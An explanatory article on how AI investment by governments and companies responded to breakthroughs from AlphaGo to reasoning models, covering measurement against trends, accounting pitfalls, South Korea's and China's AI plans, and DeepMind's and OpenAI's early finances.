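# How AI investment responded to breakthroughs, from AlphaGo to reasoning models

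## What counts as an investment response, and how can it be measured?

AI investment is the money that companies, investors and governments spend on building and running artificial intelligence. It pays for researchers, start-ups, electricity and, increasingly, data centres full of specialised chips. Between 2016 and 2025, a series of breakthroughs changed what people thought AI could do, beginning with AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Spending rose sharply after some of these breakthroughs, while most budgets changed little after others. The investment response to a breakthrough is the difference between AI spending after it and the spending expected from the earlier trend.

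The size and speed of that response matter because AI progress depends heavily on computation, which costs money. If budgets can jump after one persuasive result, AI can start improving much faster, with little warning to anyone extrapolating from the old budgets. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* includes this possibility in its model of AI takeoff, the period between AI that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. It compares roughly $20 billion a year of spending on AI software research with the $10 trillion a year that AI could add to world output at the start of that period.

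A spending overhang is the gap between what actors spend on AI and what they could quickly spend. A spending wake-up is when major actors recognise AI's economic or strategic value and raise investment as fast as they can. Other writers use "overhang" differently. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses it for how far leading labs could quickly raise their systems' capabilities, mainly by using more computing power. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats the "investment overhang" as a fixed amount of room for training budgets to grow, ten-thousandfold in total, which labs gradually use up. One commenter objected that this room doubles every couple of years because the world keeps making more AI chips.

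AI investment depends partly on how much hardware is available to buy. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and could shift that capacity to AI. Without that capacity, a company with the same cash would have had a much smaller compute overhang.

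### The breakthroughs

| Date | Breakthrough | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo (Google DeepMind) beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | Play Go better than one of the world's top professionals |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Write fluent text and pick up new tasks from a few examples |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Hold a conversation, answer questions and write code for anyone with a browser |
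| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Pass many professional and academic exams |
| September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full version) | o1 (OpenAI) | Work through long chains of steps before answering, with large gains in mathematics and coding |
| December 2024 (announced), April 2025 (released) | o3 (OpenAI) | Solve harder problems by the same method, and use tools such as web search along the way |
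| January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek, a Chinese company) | Come close to o1 in mathematics and coding, in a model anyone could download |

o1, o3 and R1 are reasoning models: language models trained to work through many steps before they answer. Developers use training compute to build a model and inference compute to run it, and a reasoning model needs more inference compute per answer. So a reasoning model could push up demand for chips even if nobody trained anything larger.

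Breakthrough dates are less certain than they look in a table. Measuring the response to o3 from its release instead of its announcement makes the lag four months shorter. Some buyers also saw the technology early. Microsoft, as OpenAI's partner, was the first of the big cloud companies to feel the effect of ChatGPT, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review of technology companies' spending.

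### The stages of money

Suppose a company tells investors in January that it will spend $10 billion on AI servers. It orders them in March, receives them in November, pays for them the following January, and starts using them that summer. A careless reader of the news could count the same $10 billion five times, or six if they also included the chipmaker's revenue.

The January statement is guidance, a company's own public forecast of its revenue or spending. Journalists often compare a company's results with the consensus, the average of stock analysts' forecasts before it reports. That comparison shows whether analysts were surprised, but not whether spending left its earlier trend, since analysts may have already expected a jump, or expected a cut that never came.

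Orders and signed leases are firmer than guidance, but payment can come years later. The ratings agency Moody's reported in February 2026 that the big cloud companies had signed about $662 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun, according to Om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers’ AI Spend* (2026). None of that sum was on their balance sheets. Payment can also come after delivery. Platformonomics notes that at the end of 2025, Amazon had not yet paid for more than $10 billion of infrastructure it had acquired.

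Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and chips. It is the best-documented stage because listed companies must report it, but the spending still comes well before the machines are running. The venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital estimated that a data centre large enough to train the next generation of models takes 18 to 24 months to build. The wait may lengthen as projects grow. In one projection, the research group Epoch AI assumes that every tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute adds a year to the lead time.

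Public money goes from a pledge (a government announces it) to an appropriation (the legislature authorises it) to an outlay (the treasury pays it out), and the capacity it funds then takes further time to start running. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) adds a step before the outlay, the obligation, at which an agency makes a legally binding commitment to spend. An appropriation is one form of budget authority, which the glossary of the US Congress's audit office, GAO (2005), defines as legal authority to enter obligations that will lead to "immediate or future outlays". This authority may last one year, several years or indefinitely.

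A headline about a $10 billion national AI programme may describe a ten-year pledge, worth $1 billion a year if every later government honours it. Comparing the full pledge with one company's capex for a single year would overstate the state's effort tenfold, even if all the money arrives. Loan guarantees are more misleading still, because budget authority, under the GAO definition, includes the expected cost to the government of backing a loan but not the loan itself. A minister can therefore truthfully announce billions in support when the legislature has set aside a small fraction of that.

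Investment figures measure different things at different stages. A plan is evidence of when executives or ministers changed their minds, and running capacity is evidence of when AI developers got more computing power. Comparing one actor's plans with another's payments makes the first actor's response look faster and larger than it was.

### Accounting traps

Even capex totals for the same year may not match. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* explains that companies define the term differently on their calls with investors. Some include finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat as purchases, while others don't. Microsoft's finance leases came to $29 billion in 2025, about a quarter of its spending as counted by Platformonomics, so a total that omits them substantially understates what the company was acquiring.

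Leaving finance leases out of capex can still be right. Epoch AI does so when it compares capex with the cash that companies earn from their operations, because signing a finance lease takes little cash. Cash from operations minus capex is free cash flow, a rough guide to how long a company can keep building without borrowing. The total that includes finance leases is usually better for measuring an investment response, since the aim is to capture everything a company decided to acquire. Even that total misses some projects, such as Meta's $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana. Meta placed it in a separate entity, of which it owns 20%, and its payments for using the site will appear as operating costs.

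Amazon's total capex, by contrast, overstates its data-centre spending because it also covers warehouses, delivery vehicles and satellites. Platformonomics attributes $96.5 billion of the $134.7 billion that Amazon spent in 2025 to Amazon Web Services, its cloud division, which leaves $38.2 billion for the rest of the business.

Measured investment also depends on which companies are counted. Hyperscalers are the largest operators of cloud data centres, and the four usually counted are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI adds Oracle, while Morgan Stanley has counted 11 hyperscalers and Synergy Research 21.

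Differences between companies' fiscal years cause errors that are easier to miss. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so ChatGPT came out five months into its fiscal 2023. Nvidia's fiscal 2024 ended in January 2024 and covers almost exactly the calendar year 2023. Matching figures by fiscal-year label instead of by month can shift the apparent date of a response by half a year or more, which is a large error when the lag being measured may be only a year or two. Using quarterly figures mostly solves this.

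Spending can also rise because of prices alone. A company that pays 30% more per server and buys the same number spends 30% more but gains no capacity. This was a problem by spring 2026. Second Thoughts describes a memory shortage that was raising the price of laptops and phones, and soaring rents for four-year-old AI accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs). Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* avoids the problem by treating money spent on computation as a number of chips and ignoring any rise in their price. That is a fair simplification in a model, but in real accounts an increase in spending may partly reflect higher prices.

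Relabelled money is harder to detect. If a ministry spends 100 on AI and 50 on robotics, then relabels the robotics programme as AI, its reported AI budget grows by half without any new spending. Conversely, a company's total spending can hide a real shift towards AI. Meta cut its total capex in the year after ChatGPT while it was redirecting its plans towards AI.

Still, hyperscaler capex is a decent proxy for spending on AI hardware in recent years. Epoch AI estimates that the four companies and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The research firm CreditSights expected about 75% of hyperscaler capex in 2026 to go to AI, according to Silicon Canals. The investment manager PIMCO found that the growth in US imports of servers and chips since 2023, together with the much smaller growth in data-centre construction, roughly matched the companies' own reports. Capex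 would be a much weaker proxy for 2016 or 2020, when far less of it was related to AI.

Capex also doesn't reflect changes in how companies use the machines they already own. Epoch AI judges that the five best-resourced AI developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they could train much larger models for a while by taking over existing chips, without new capex.

### Measuring against a trend

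If a company's AI spending had grown 15% a year and stood at 100 when the breakthrough came, its trend spending *t* years later is 100 × 1.15<sup>*t*</sup>. The excess is whatever the company spends above that.

| Year after breakthrough | Actual spending | Earlier trend | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 115 | −10 |
| 2 | 160 | 132 | 28 |
| 3 | 265 | 152 | 113 |

The response lag is the time from a breakthrough to the first period in which spending clearly exceeds the earlier trend. Here it is two years. AI investment reached a record in the first year, but it rose by less than the earlier trend predicted, so the record was not evidence of a response. By the third year, the company spends 165 more than at the start. The earlier trend accounts for 52 of that increase, and the response is the remaining 113.

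The measured lag and size of the response depend on the trend. If the analyst had chosen a different run of earlier years and got 25% growth, the trend would be 125, 156 and 195. With the same spending, the second-year excess would shrink to 4, too small to call clear, so the lag would become three years and the final excess would fall to about 70.

Real series have the same weakness. Epoch AI used the standard method, fitting a constant growth rate to the logarithm of quarterly figures, and found that the capex of the four hyperscalers and Oracle grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. It used the same method to project when capex would exceed the companies' operating cash flow. Varying the start of the cash series between early 2022 and the second quarter of 2023 moved that date by about half a year. The 70% growth rate also doesn't measure a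 response by itself, because the series begins around GPT-4's release. Measuring a response requires fitting a second line to the years before the breakthrough and extending it forward for comparison.

### Why timing does not prove cause

A clear excess in investment after a breakthrough may still have little to do with that breakthrough, partly because several came so close together. GPT-4 followed ChatGPT by less than four months, and R1 appeared a month after OpenAI announced o3. Annual budgets can't separate the effects of events that close together, and quarterly budgets barely can.

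Budgets were also changing for other reasons. The pandemic pushed shopping and office work online, which led Amazon to build warehouses and raised demand for ordinary cloud services. When ChatGPT appeared, the US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates at the fastest pace in decades. Without ChatGPT, spending might well have fallen below its old trend, in which case the measured excess is too small. However, S&P Global (2026) calculates that firms in the S&P 500 held 3.3 times their annual capex in cash in 2021, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. That cash made a large response possible, but companies might have spent some of it on buildings and machines anyway.

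Google is a good example of the difficulty. Platformonomics describes several years of flat or falling capex there, during which the company skipped its usual replacement of old equipment, and then a steep rise in 2024. Some of that rise was probably overdue maintenance. Microsoft slowed data-centre building and gave up leases in late 2024, shortly after o1 came out, but the timing alone doesn't show that reasoning models made it want fewer data centres. The company was renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI at the time, and within a quarter it had withdrawn its forecast of slower growth.

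A long lag between a breakthrough and spending doesn't prove that companies were slow to recognize its importance either. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, describes AI labs worrying that they had spent too little on compute, in some cases because they had failed to secure the power, chips or leases they needed. Such a lab may have recognized the need to invest long before its spending could show it. Orders and internal decisions help distinguish slow recognition from delayed spending, as do comparisons between companies with different exposure to the same breakthrough. Executives' stated reasons are also useful, but after 2022 chief executives had a strong incentive to describe any large expense as part of an AI strategy.

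## What did governments spend after AlphaGo?

No government responded to AlphaGo faster than South Korea's. Kwon Young-man writes, in a policy survey published with Han's *인공지능, 소재 개발에 침투하다* (2019), that Koreans had taken for granted that Lee Sedol, a national champion, would win 5–0 or 4–1. Lee lost 4–1, and on 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, the government announced that it would invest 1 trillion won ($863 million, as converted by the technology news site Synced, 2018) in AI research over five years.

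The government could not have designed a five-year research programme in two days, and parts of this one were already under way. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* describes the government's plans as they stood on 14 March, before the final game. The science ministry had decided to speed up its work on an "intelligent information society" and planned to support a private AI research institute due to open in the first half of the year. The industry ministry promised to raise its research funding for robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion to 20 billion won a year. So the match probably changed the plan's size and timing more than its contents.

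### How much of the trillion won was new?

The government was already paying for AI research before the match, and it counted that money towards the trillion. The best guide to how much of the trillion was new is *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a study of priorities for AI funding by 이동욱 (Lee Dong-wook), a researcher at KISTEP, the state institute that evaluates South Korea's research spending. It puts the 2016 budget at 135.2 billion won and projects growth of about 5% a year to 2020, which can serve as the trend from before the match. The third column below assumes that the government spent the rest of the trillion evenly over the four years after 2016.

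| Year | Projected without the pledge (billion won) | With the pledge, spread evenly after 2016 (billion won) | Excess (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 135.2 | 135.2 | 0 |
| 2017 | 142.0 | 216.2 | 74.2 |
| 2018 | 145.4 | 216.2 | 70.8 |
| 2019 | 155.1 | 216.2 | 61.1 |
| 2020 | 166.4 | 216.2 | 49.8 |
| Total | 744.1 | 1,000.0 | 255.9 |

About three-quarters of the trillion won South Korea pledged would have come anyway. The new money was roughly 256 billion won, or about $215 million at the exchange rate of the time. Annual funding would rise to 60% above its 2016 level, but only 42% above the trend for 2017 to 2020. Over all five years, the pledge exceeds the trend by 34%.

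An even spread is the simplest assumption, though research budgets rarely jump by 60% in a year and then stay flat. If funding had grown at a constant rate from 2016, reaching the same total would have required increases of about 20% a year. The budget would then have been 14% above the trend in 2017 and 67% above it in 2020. Under either assumption, 2017 was the first full budget year in which the pledge could have raised spending clearly above the trend, even though the announcement took two days.

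Machine learning, the method behind AlphaGo, received 2.9 billion won in 2016, about 2% of the government's existing AI funding, while brain science and engineering received 47.6 billion. Lee Dong-wook surveyed experts, who ranked machine learning as the most important core AI technology. He recommended concentrating the new money on machine learning, neuromorphic chips (chips modelled on the brain) and "convergence intelligence". A tenth of the extra 256 billion won would have more than doubled the 18.9 billion that machine learning was due to receive over the five years.

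The new grants could also have gone to existing projects with new titles. Lee Dong-wook reports that ministries and companies competed fiercely for the money, and that some applicants presented existing projects as AI.

### Where the Korean money went

Under the plan, Samsung, LG, Hyundai and other firms were to set up the joint research institute near Seoul. The state would fund research projects there "once the private companies set up the research institute", according to the science ministry, quoted in GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. The institute opened in October 2016, according to a chronology by SPRI, a Korean software-policy institute. That was seven months after the match and at least three months later than the ministry had intended in March.

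The government announced further AI plans after March. In May it added AI-related industries to its national technology strategy and set a 2018 deadline for bringing language and vision systems to market early, ETNews reported. In August a new science strategy council, which President Park Geun-hye had created after the match, chose AI as one of five "growth engines" and approved a 768 billion won AI project. This sum may overlap with the trillion won pledged in March, so adding the two could overstate the total. Lee Dong-wook describes both but bases his estimate of the extra money on the March pledge alone.

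Park left office in March 2017 after her impeachment. Her successor, Moon Jae-in, reorganised the science ministry, and in April 2018 his government abolished Park's strategy council and merged its work into another presidential body, according to JST's *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 主要国の研究開発戦略（2019年）* (2019), a Japanese review of national research policies. The council, which had chosen the 768 billion won project, lasted about two years, less than half the five years of the original pledge.

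AI policy continued after the change of president. Park's government had published a long-term plan in December 2016, promising ten years of support for the country's best university AI laboratories, and Moon's published another in November 2017. Kwon points out that both plans grouped AI with other technologies such as cloud computing and big data. That makes it hard to say how much of either plan was AI spending.

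Two Korean professors saw few results from the government's push into AI. In the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal*, published about 18 months after the match, the computing professor Kim Yeoung-hwan said there had been "little change", although government, business and the media had started to see AI's importance. The economist Park Dae-keun said that AI investment had become a popular government catchphrase, but that the country had trained too few engineers. Their impressions can't establish what the treasury paid, and the first full budget year after the match had not yet ended. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the money pledged in March 2016 had reached laboratories.

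In May 2018 the South Korean government announced a larger plan, worth 2.2 trillion won by 2022. Telecompaper's *South Korea to invest KRW 2.2 trillion in AI sector by 2022* (2018) puts its value at about $2 billion. The plan covered large projects in defence, medicine and public safety, six AI graduate schools, and part of the cost of a national supercomputer that start-ups could use, according to OpenGov Asia (2018). The government also wanted 5,000 new specialists, 1,400 to research AI and 3,600 to manage data.

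The new plan averages 440 billion won a year from 2018 to 2022, more than twice the average of the 2016 plan and 2.6 times what Lee Dong-wook had projected for 2020 without any pledge. But the new plan covers infrastructure that his figures may not include, and it overlaps with the 2016 plan for three years, so some money may be counted in both. Both totals are amounts pledged rather than spent.

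AlphaGo was also no longer the main reason for spending more. Synced contrasts the 2016 pledge, which followed the shock of the match, with the 2018 plan, which it attributes to pressure from China. OpenGov Asia likewise describes the plan as a response to the much larger sums that foreign competitors were receiving. (South Korea's ambitions have since grown far beyond either plan: in March 2026 it proposed to invest 10 trillion won in AI that year through a state fund, according to APP's *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund*.)

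### Did AlphaGo cause China's plan?

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, 3–0. In July the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Under the plan, China was to match advanced countries in AI technology and applications by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and lead the world in theory, technology and applications by 2030.

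In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 frightened the United States into spending heavily on science and space. On this view, the matches showed China's leaders that the country was behind in an important technology, and they mobilised the state to catch up. The dates seem to fit, since China's AI plan came out about two months after Ke Jie's defeat.

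China's interest in AI is older than that, though. Kwon traces it to June 2014, when President Xi Jinping told the Chinese Academy of Sciences that the country needed a plan for developing AI to upgrade its industry. In May 2015 AI entered national policy through *Made in China 2025*, the government's programme for modernising manufacturing. In May 2016, a year before the Ke Jie match, the state planning commission, the science ministry and other bodies issued a three-year plan for AI alone. It proposed support from the central budget and special construction funds, along with technical standards, wider patent protection and training.

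Ke Jie's defeat therefore can't explain why China decided to develop AI. The earlier match against Lee Sedol is more likely to have had some influence, because the May 2016 plan came two months after it. But several ministries had to agree on that plan, so it was probably in preparation before the match, and Xi's speech and *Made in China 2025* both came before the match.

A weaker version of the Sputnik account, in which AlphaGo helped raise the government's ambitions, is harder to dismiss. The 2016 plan came from ministries and ran for three years, whereas the 2017 plan came from the cabinet, ran to 2030 and aimed at world leadership. AlphaGo may have contributed to the change, but so may the three reports on AI that the White House published in late 2016. According to Kwon, the Chinese plan described AI as a new field of international competition and a strategic technology for national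 security. That would make sense as a reaction either to American policy or to AlphaGo, whose developer belonged to Google. The order of public events can't separate the two explanations, though dated drafts of the plan could show when the 2030 goal first appeared.

South Korea's 2018 spending increase was partly a reaction to China, so if AlphaGo hastened the Chinese plan, it also affected South Korea indirectly. Using China as a control for South Korean spending would then miss some of AlphaGo's influence, because the match would have affected both countries.

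### What the Chinese figures measure

Synced cites the best-known figure from the Chinese plan, a goal of an AI industry worth about $150 billion by 2030. This is a target for the industry's size, not a government budget, so it can't be compared with South Korea's 2.2 trillion won. Companies could meet the target by selling more AI products, even if the state spent nothing.

Local governments announced figures that look more like spending. In May 2018 the city of Tianjin said it would set up funds totaling 100 billion yuan (about $16 billion) to support its AI industry. South Korea's whole national plan came to only slightly more than an eighth of this, according to OpenGov Asia.

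The comparison is misleading because the South Korean plan was a government programme for research and infrastructure, while Tianjin was announcing investment funds. Chinese local funds usually seek much of their capital from state-owned companies, banks and private investors, and invest it over many years. Their announced size is often a fundraising goal. Even if Tianjin's funds raised the full amount, only part of it might be public money, and that part might buy stakes in companies instead of paying for research. Tianjin's target was also more than a tenth of the 2030 target for the national industry, which is another reason to doubt that it was a realistic forecast of near-term AI spending.

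Estimating the spending response from China's announcements would therefore greatly overstate it. The 2017 plan shows that AI had become a national priority, and Tianjin's funds suggest that local officials were aware of this.

### Other national strategies

Most other rich countries took one to two years to publish a national AI strategy, and they committed modest sums. In March 2017, Canada published what Kwon calls the world's first national AI strategy, which provided C$125 million over five years, mainly to train and attract researchers. France's strategy, published in March 2018, promised €1.5 billion by 2022, according to a comparison by Japan's Cabinet Office. Britain followed a month later with a "sector deal" between the government and industry.

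Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, ordered the creation of an AI strategy council in April 2016, a month after the Lee Sedol match. The council published its strategy in March 2017, attributing Japan's weakness in AI to too little investment in research, a shortage of specialists and poor use of data. Two years later, the Cabinet Office conceded in an updated strategy that the country was still not competitive enough in AI.

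Of these governments, only South Korea's has a well-documented link to AlphaGo. Kwon says the match prompted the Korean policies, but attributes Japan's to slow growth and an ageing population, and Canada's to a wish to build on its strength in research. Kwon's survey is short and may omit examples in the original documents, so it is weak evidence that AlphaGo played no part elsewhere. But a mention of the match in a government's strategy wouldn't show that the match changed its budget.

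After South Korea and Japan, the United States was the quickest to produce plans and reports. The White House created a subcommittee on machine learning and AI on 3 May 2016, seven weeks after the match, and in June told another group to write a national research plan. That plan appeared in October with a report containing 23 recommendations, and a report on automation and the economy followed in December. The Trump administration's budget request for 2019 was the first to list AI among the government's research priorities.

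Federal budgets for computing research barely grew over the same period. The government's main programme for coordinating such research, which covers more than 25 agencies, had a budget of $4.38 billion in 2015, $4.49 billion in 2016 and $4.54 billion in 2017, according to SPRI. Growth slowed from 2.5% to 1.1% in the year after the match. AI was one of ten areas in the programme, along with supercomputing and information security, so AI funding could have risen sharply, but most of the increase would have had to come from other computing research.

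## What did companies spend between AlphaGo and ChatGPT?

Technology companies responded to AlphaGo mainly by paying for researchers, though they had already been competing to hire them before the match. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio estimated that the world had only about 50 experts in deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind AlphaGo. About a dozen worked at DeepMind, which had a staff of about 50, and Bengio told MIT Technology Review that this was probably the main reason for the purchase. Google paid £400 million, or about £8 million per employee and £33 million per expert.

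Pay rose with so few people to hire. DeepMind's staff costs came to around $345,000 per employee in 2016, on a New York Times estimate cited in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. By 2018, AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, according to The Independent's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*. OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory, paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1 million, and he said he had turned down offers several times as large. (The competition continues: in August 2026, DeepMind was still hiring more researchers and engineers than it lost, Fortune (2026) reported.)

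Many of the recruits came from universities. Between 2004 and 2018, more than 200 AI professors left North American universities for industry, wholly or partly, according to Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*. Companies could offer them engineers, data and computers as well as money. DeepMind also gave money to universities, including £8.1 million in 2017, equal to 4% of its staff spending that year.

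### DeepMind's accounts

DeepMind is the best-documented case because British law required it to keep publishing accounts after Google bought it. The table combines DeepMind's filings with figures journalists took from them. Early staff costs come from Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017), and early losses come from City A.M.'s *Google's DeepMind tripled its multimillion pound spending on artificial intelligence tech talent* (2017).

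| Year | Total costs (£ million) | Change | Staff and related costs (£ million) | Profit or loss (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 38 | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 54 | +42% | 44 | −34 |
| 2016 | 164 | +203% | 105 | −94 |
| 2017 | 334 | +104% | 200 | −302 |
| 2018 | 568 | +70% | 398 | −470 |
| 2019 | 717 | +26% | 468 | −477 |
| 2020 | 780 | +9% | 473 | +44 |
| 2021 | 1,254 | +61% | 969 | +102 |
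| 2022 | 1,010 | −19% | 595 | +61 |

DeepMind's costs were already rising after Google bought it, but they rose much faster from 2016. If they had kept growing at 42% a year, they would have reached £77 million in 2016 and £155 million in 2018. Actual costs over the three years exceeded that trend by about £725 million (roughly $940 million), more than four times the new money in South Korea's five-year pledge. This estimate is uncertain because the 42% rate is based on only one year's growth. If DeepMind had been on course to double its costs every year, the excess would be only about £308 million.

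Some of the jump in DeepMind's costs in 2016 may come from a change in how Alphabet's companies charged each other. That year DeepMind recorded a £41.1 million management fee, which covered property and computer systems. Its costs other than staff were only £10 million in 2015, so it can't have paid a similar fee then. It also reported its first revenue in 2016, £40.2 million, all from the rest of Alphabet, which almost cancelled out the new fee. But staff costs rose 137%, so there was a real increase in spending too.

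Annual accounts can't show whether that increase began before or after the match in March 2016. Google also had earlier evidence of AlphaGo's ability, because the program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. Google may have paid for more researchers because of AlphaGo's progress, or because it had planned a large laboratory since 2014. By the measure used here, the response lag at DeepMind was less than a year, but AlphaGo is only a plausible cause of the increase.

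Even this response was small for Alphabet. DeepMind's costs in 2016 were equivalent to about 1% of its parent's $19 billion profit.

The rise in staff costs also overstates how much extra research the money bought. DeepMind had around 700 employees in 2017, according to Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions*, and around 1,000 in 2019, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* (2020). Headcount therefore rose by about 43%, while staff costs per employee rose by about 64%, from £286,000 to £468,000. The headcounts are approximate and the costs include travel and other expenses, but more than half of the increase in staff costs probably came from a higher cost per person.

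The jump in 2021 is even less likely to reflect hiring. Staff costs doubled that year and then fell by 39% in 2022. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) attributes part of the 2021 increase to stock-based pay, whose cost can change a lot even when the number of researchers doesn't.

DeepMind's costs are a better guide to Alphabet's AI spending than its losses. DeepMind went from a loss of £477 million in 2019 to a profit of £44 million in 2020, even though its costs rose, because its revenue more than tripled to £826 million. All of that revenue came from Alphabet, which could choose what to pay its own subsidiary. A source told CNBC that the increase might be "creative accounting", according to TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021). Alphabet had also waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019.

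Staff made up 70% of DeepMind's costs in 2018, but that figure overstates how much DeepMind favored people over machines. It owned only about £0.5 million of equipment and furniture at the end of 2021. It ran mostly on Google's cloud and TPUs, which it generally rented at a discount, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Making Sense of DeepMind’s First-Ever Profit* (2021). Google counted the cost of buying those machines in its own capex. OpenAI is a useful comparison because no large technology company owned it. In its first year, it also spent most of its money on staff, with more than $7 million of its $11 million going to pay and benefits.

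### OpenAI's billion dollars

OpenAI started in December 2015, three months before the Lee Sedol match, so the match could not have prompted its founding. Its backers, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, committed $1 billion. OpenAI said at launch that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

OpenAI's non-profit received about $129 million in its first four full years, or 13% of the pledge. Its *Form 990*, the tax return that American charities file, shows contributions of $13.8 million in 2016 and $33.2 million in 2017. Total revenue was $50.0 million in 2018 and $31.9 million in 2019, according to Siviq's compilation of the same series of tax returns. Some of the money arrived later than promised. OpenAI's *Schedule O* records a $20 million contribution pledged in 2017 and received in 2018.

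The expenses of OpenAI's non-profit grew from $11.2 million in 2016 to $51.5 million in 2018, when they slightly exceeded its revenue. In March 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, which could raise money from investors but limited their returns. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment. That July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, almost eight times what the non-profit had received in four years. It was the first of Microsoft's several investments in OpenAI.

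The non-profit's reported expenses fell by 94% in 2019, to $3.3 million, because most of the work had moved to the new company. Its tax returns therefore understate OpenAI's spending in the year it gained its largest backer. Microsoft's $1 billion doesn't measure that year's spending either, because OpenAI could use it over several years. OpenAI also agreed to run its systems on Microsoft's cloud, so part of the money would return to Microsoft as fees.

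### How computing power grew without large budgets

The compute used to train the largest AI systems grew much faster than laboratories' budgets. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that this compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. That analysis ended with AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that used far more compute than most systems of its time, so the trend looked unusually steep. Epoch AI, using data on many more systems, now estimates growth of four to five times a year since 2010.

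Training costs rose more slowly, by about 2.4 times a year since 2016 on Epoch AI's estimate, because newer chips do more calculations per dollar. That is still fast, but costs started very low. If a company's largest training run costs $10,000 and the cost grows 2.4 times a year, a run will cost about $800,000 after five years and $63 million after ten, which is only 0.6% of a $10 billion capital budget. After three more years, it will cost nearly $900 million, or 9% of that budget.

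A company may increase its training compute for a decade before AI becomes a major expense. A hundred training runs at $5 million each would have cost $500 million in 2020, about half a percent of the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft that year. Fast growth in compute before ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence of a large investment response.

### What the big companies were building

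Total capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rose from $23.8 billion in 2015 to $94.2 billion in 2020, according to the data site Voronoi. In 2022 the four companies spent about $156 billion. Amazon spent $63.6 billion of that, Alphabet $31.5 billion and Meta $32.0 billion, according to their annual reports. Microsoft spent about $28.5 billion, a figure calculated backward from growth rates in Platformonomics.

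| Period | Capex at start ($ billion) | Capex at end ($ billion) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | 23.8 | 94.2 | 32% |
| 2020–2022 | 94.2 | 156 | 29% |
| 2015–2022 | 23.8 | 156 | 31% |
| 2015–2022, without Amazon | 19.2 | 92 | 25% |

The baseline growth rate before ChatGPT is therefore about 31% a year. Continued growth at that rate from 2022 would give roughly $204 billion in 2023, $267 billion in 2024 and $350 billion in 2025.

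This baseline is approximate. Voronoi's totals probably leave out some finance leases, since it gives $224 billion for 2024 and Platformonomics gives $251 billion. The 2022 figures for Meta and Microsoft include finance leases, so the start and end of the series aren't fully comparable. Amazon's pandemic warehouses have a larger effect, because including them inflates the baseline against which later AI spending is measured. Using the 25% rate for the other three companies avoids that problem but excludes the largest cloud provider.

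Most of the capex in these years paid for businesses that were growing anyway. Amazon was building warehouses, as well as data centres for its cloud customers. Google spent the most of the four before the AI boom because of its search engine and YouTube, according to Platformonomics. Meta needed servers for its social networks. Capex at Amazon's cloud business fell as a share of that business's revenue between 2015 and 2023, whereas a large AI build-up would have raised it.

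These budgets included some AI. Search, advertising and social feeds used machine learning, and in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, Meta told investors that AI capacity would account for substantially all of its capex growth in 2023. Meta wanted much of that capacity to recommend posts and videos and to target advertisements. Those uses already earned money, so Meta could justify the spending without a new breakthrough.

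### Did AlphaGo matter for the later surge?

AlphaGo gave companies little reason to buy more machines because it had no obvious product. TechTalks explains that developers often have to train systems like DeepMind's in the setting where they will work, which makes each new use expensive. Alphabet found some uses, such as cutting its data centres' electricity use, but outsiders couldn't buy a general AlphaGo service. The Next Web (2021) noted that DeepMind's main customer was still Alphabet, its owner, nearly five years after the match.

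AlphaGo may still have prepared companies to spend later. DeepMind grew from about 50 people to about 1,000 between 2014 and 2019. Some of its researchers took their experience elsewhere, including Arthur Mensch, who co-founded Mistral AI, a French company that raised €105 million in its first funding round in 2023, according to Sifted. Sifted also counted twenty researchers behind Google's milestone papers who had left over an eight-year period to found companies such as Cohere and Character.AI or to join other laboratories. Without these people, a company with billions to spend on chips in 2023 would have had a harder time using the chips.

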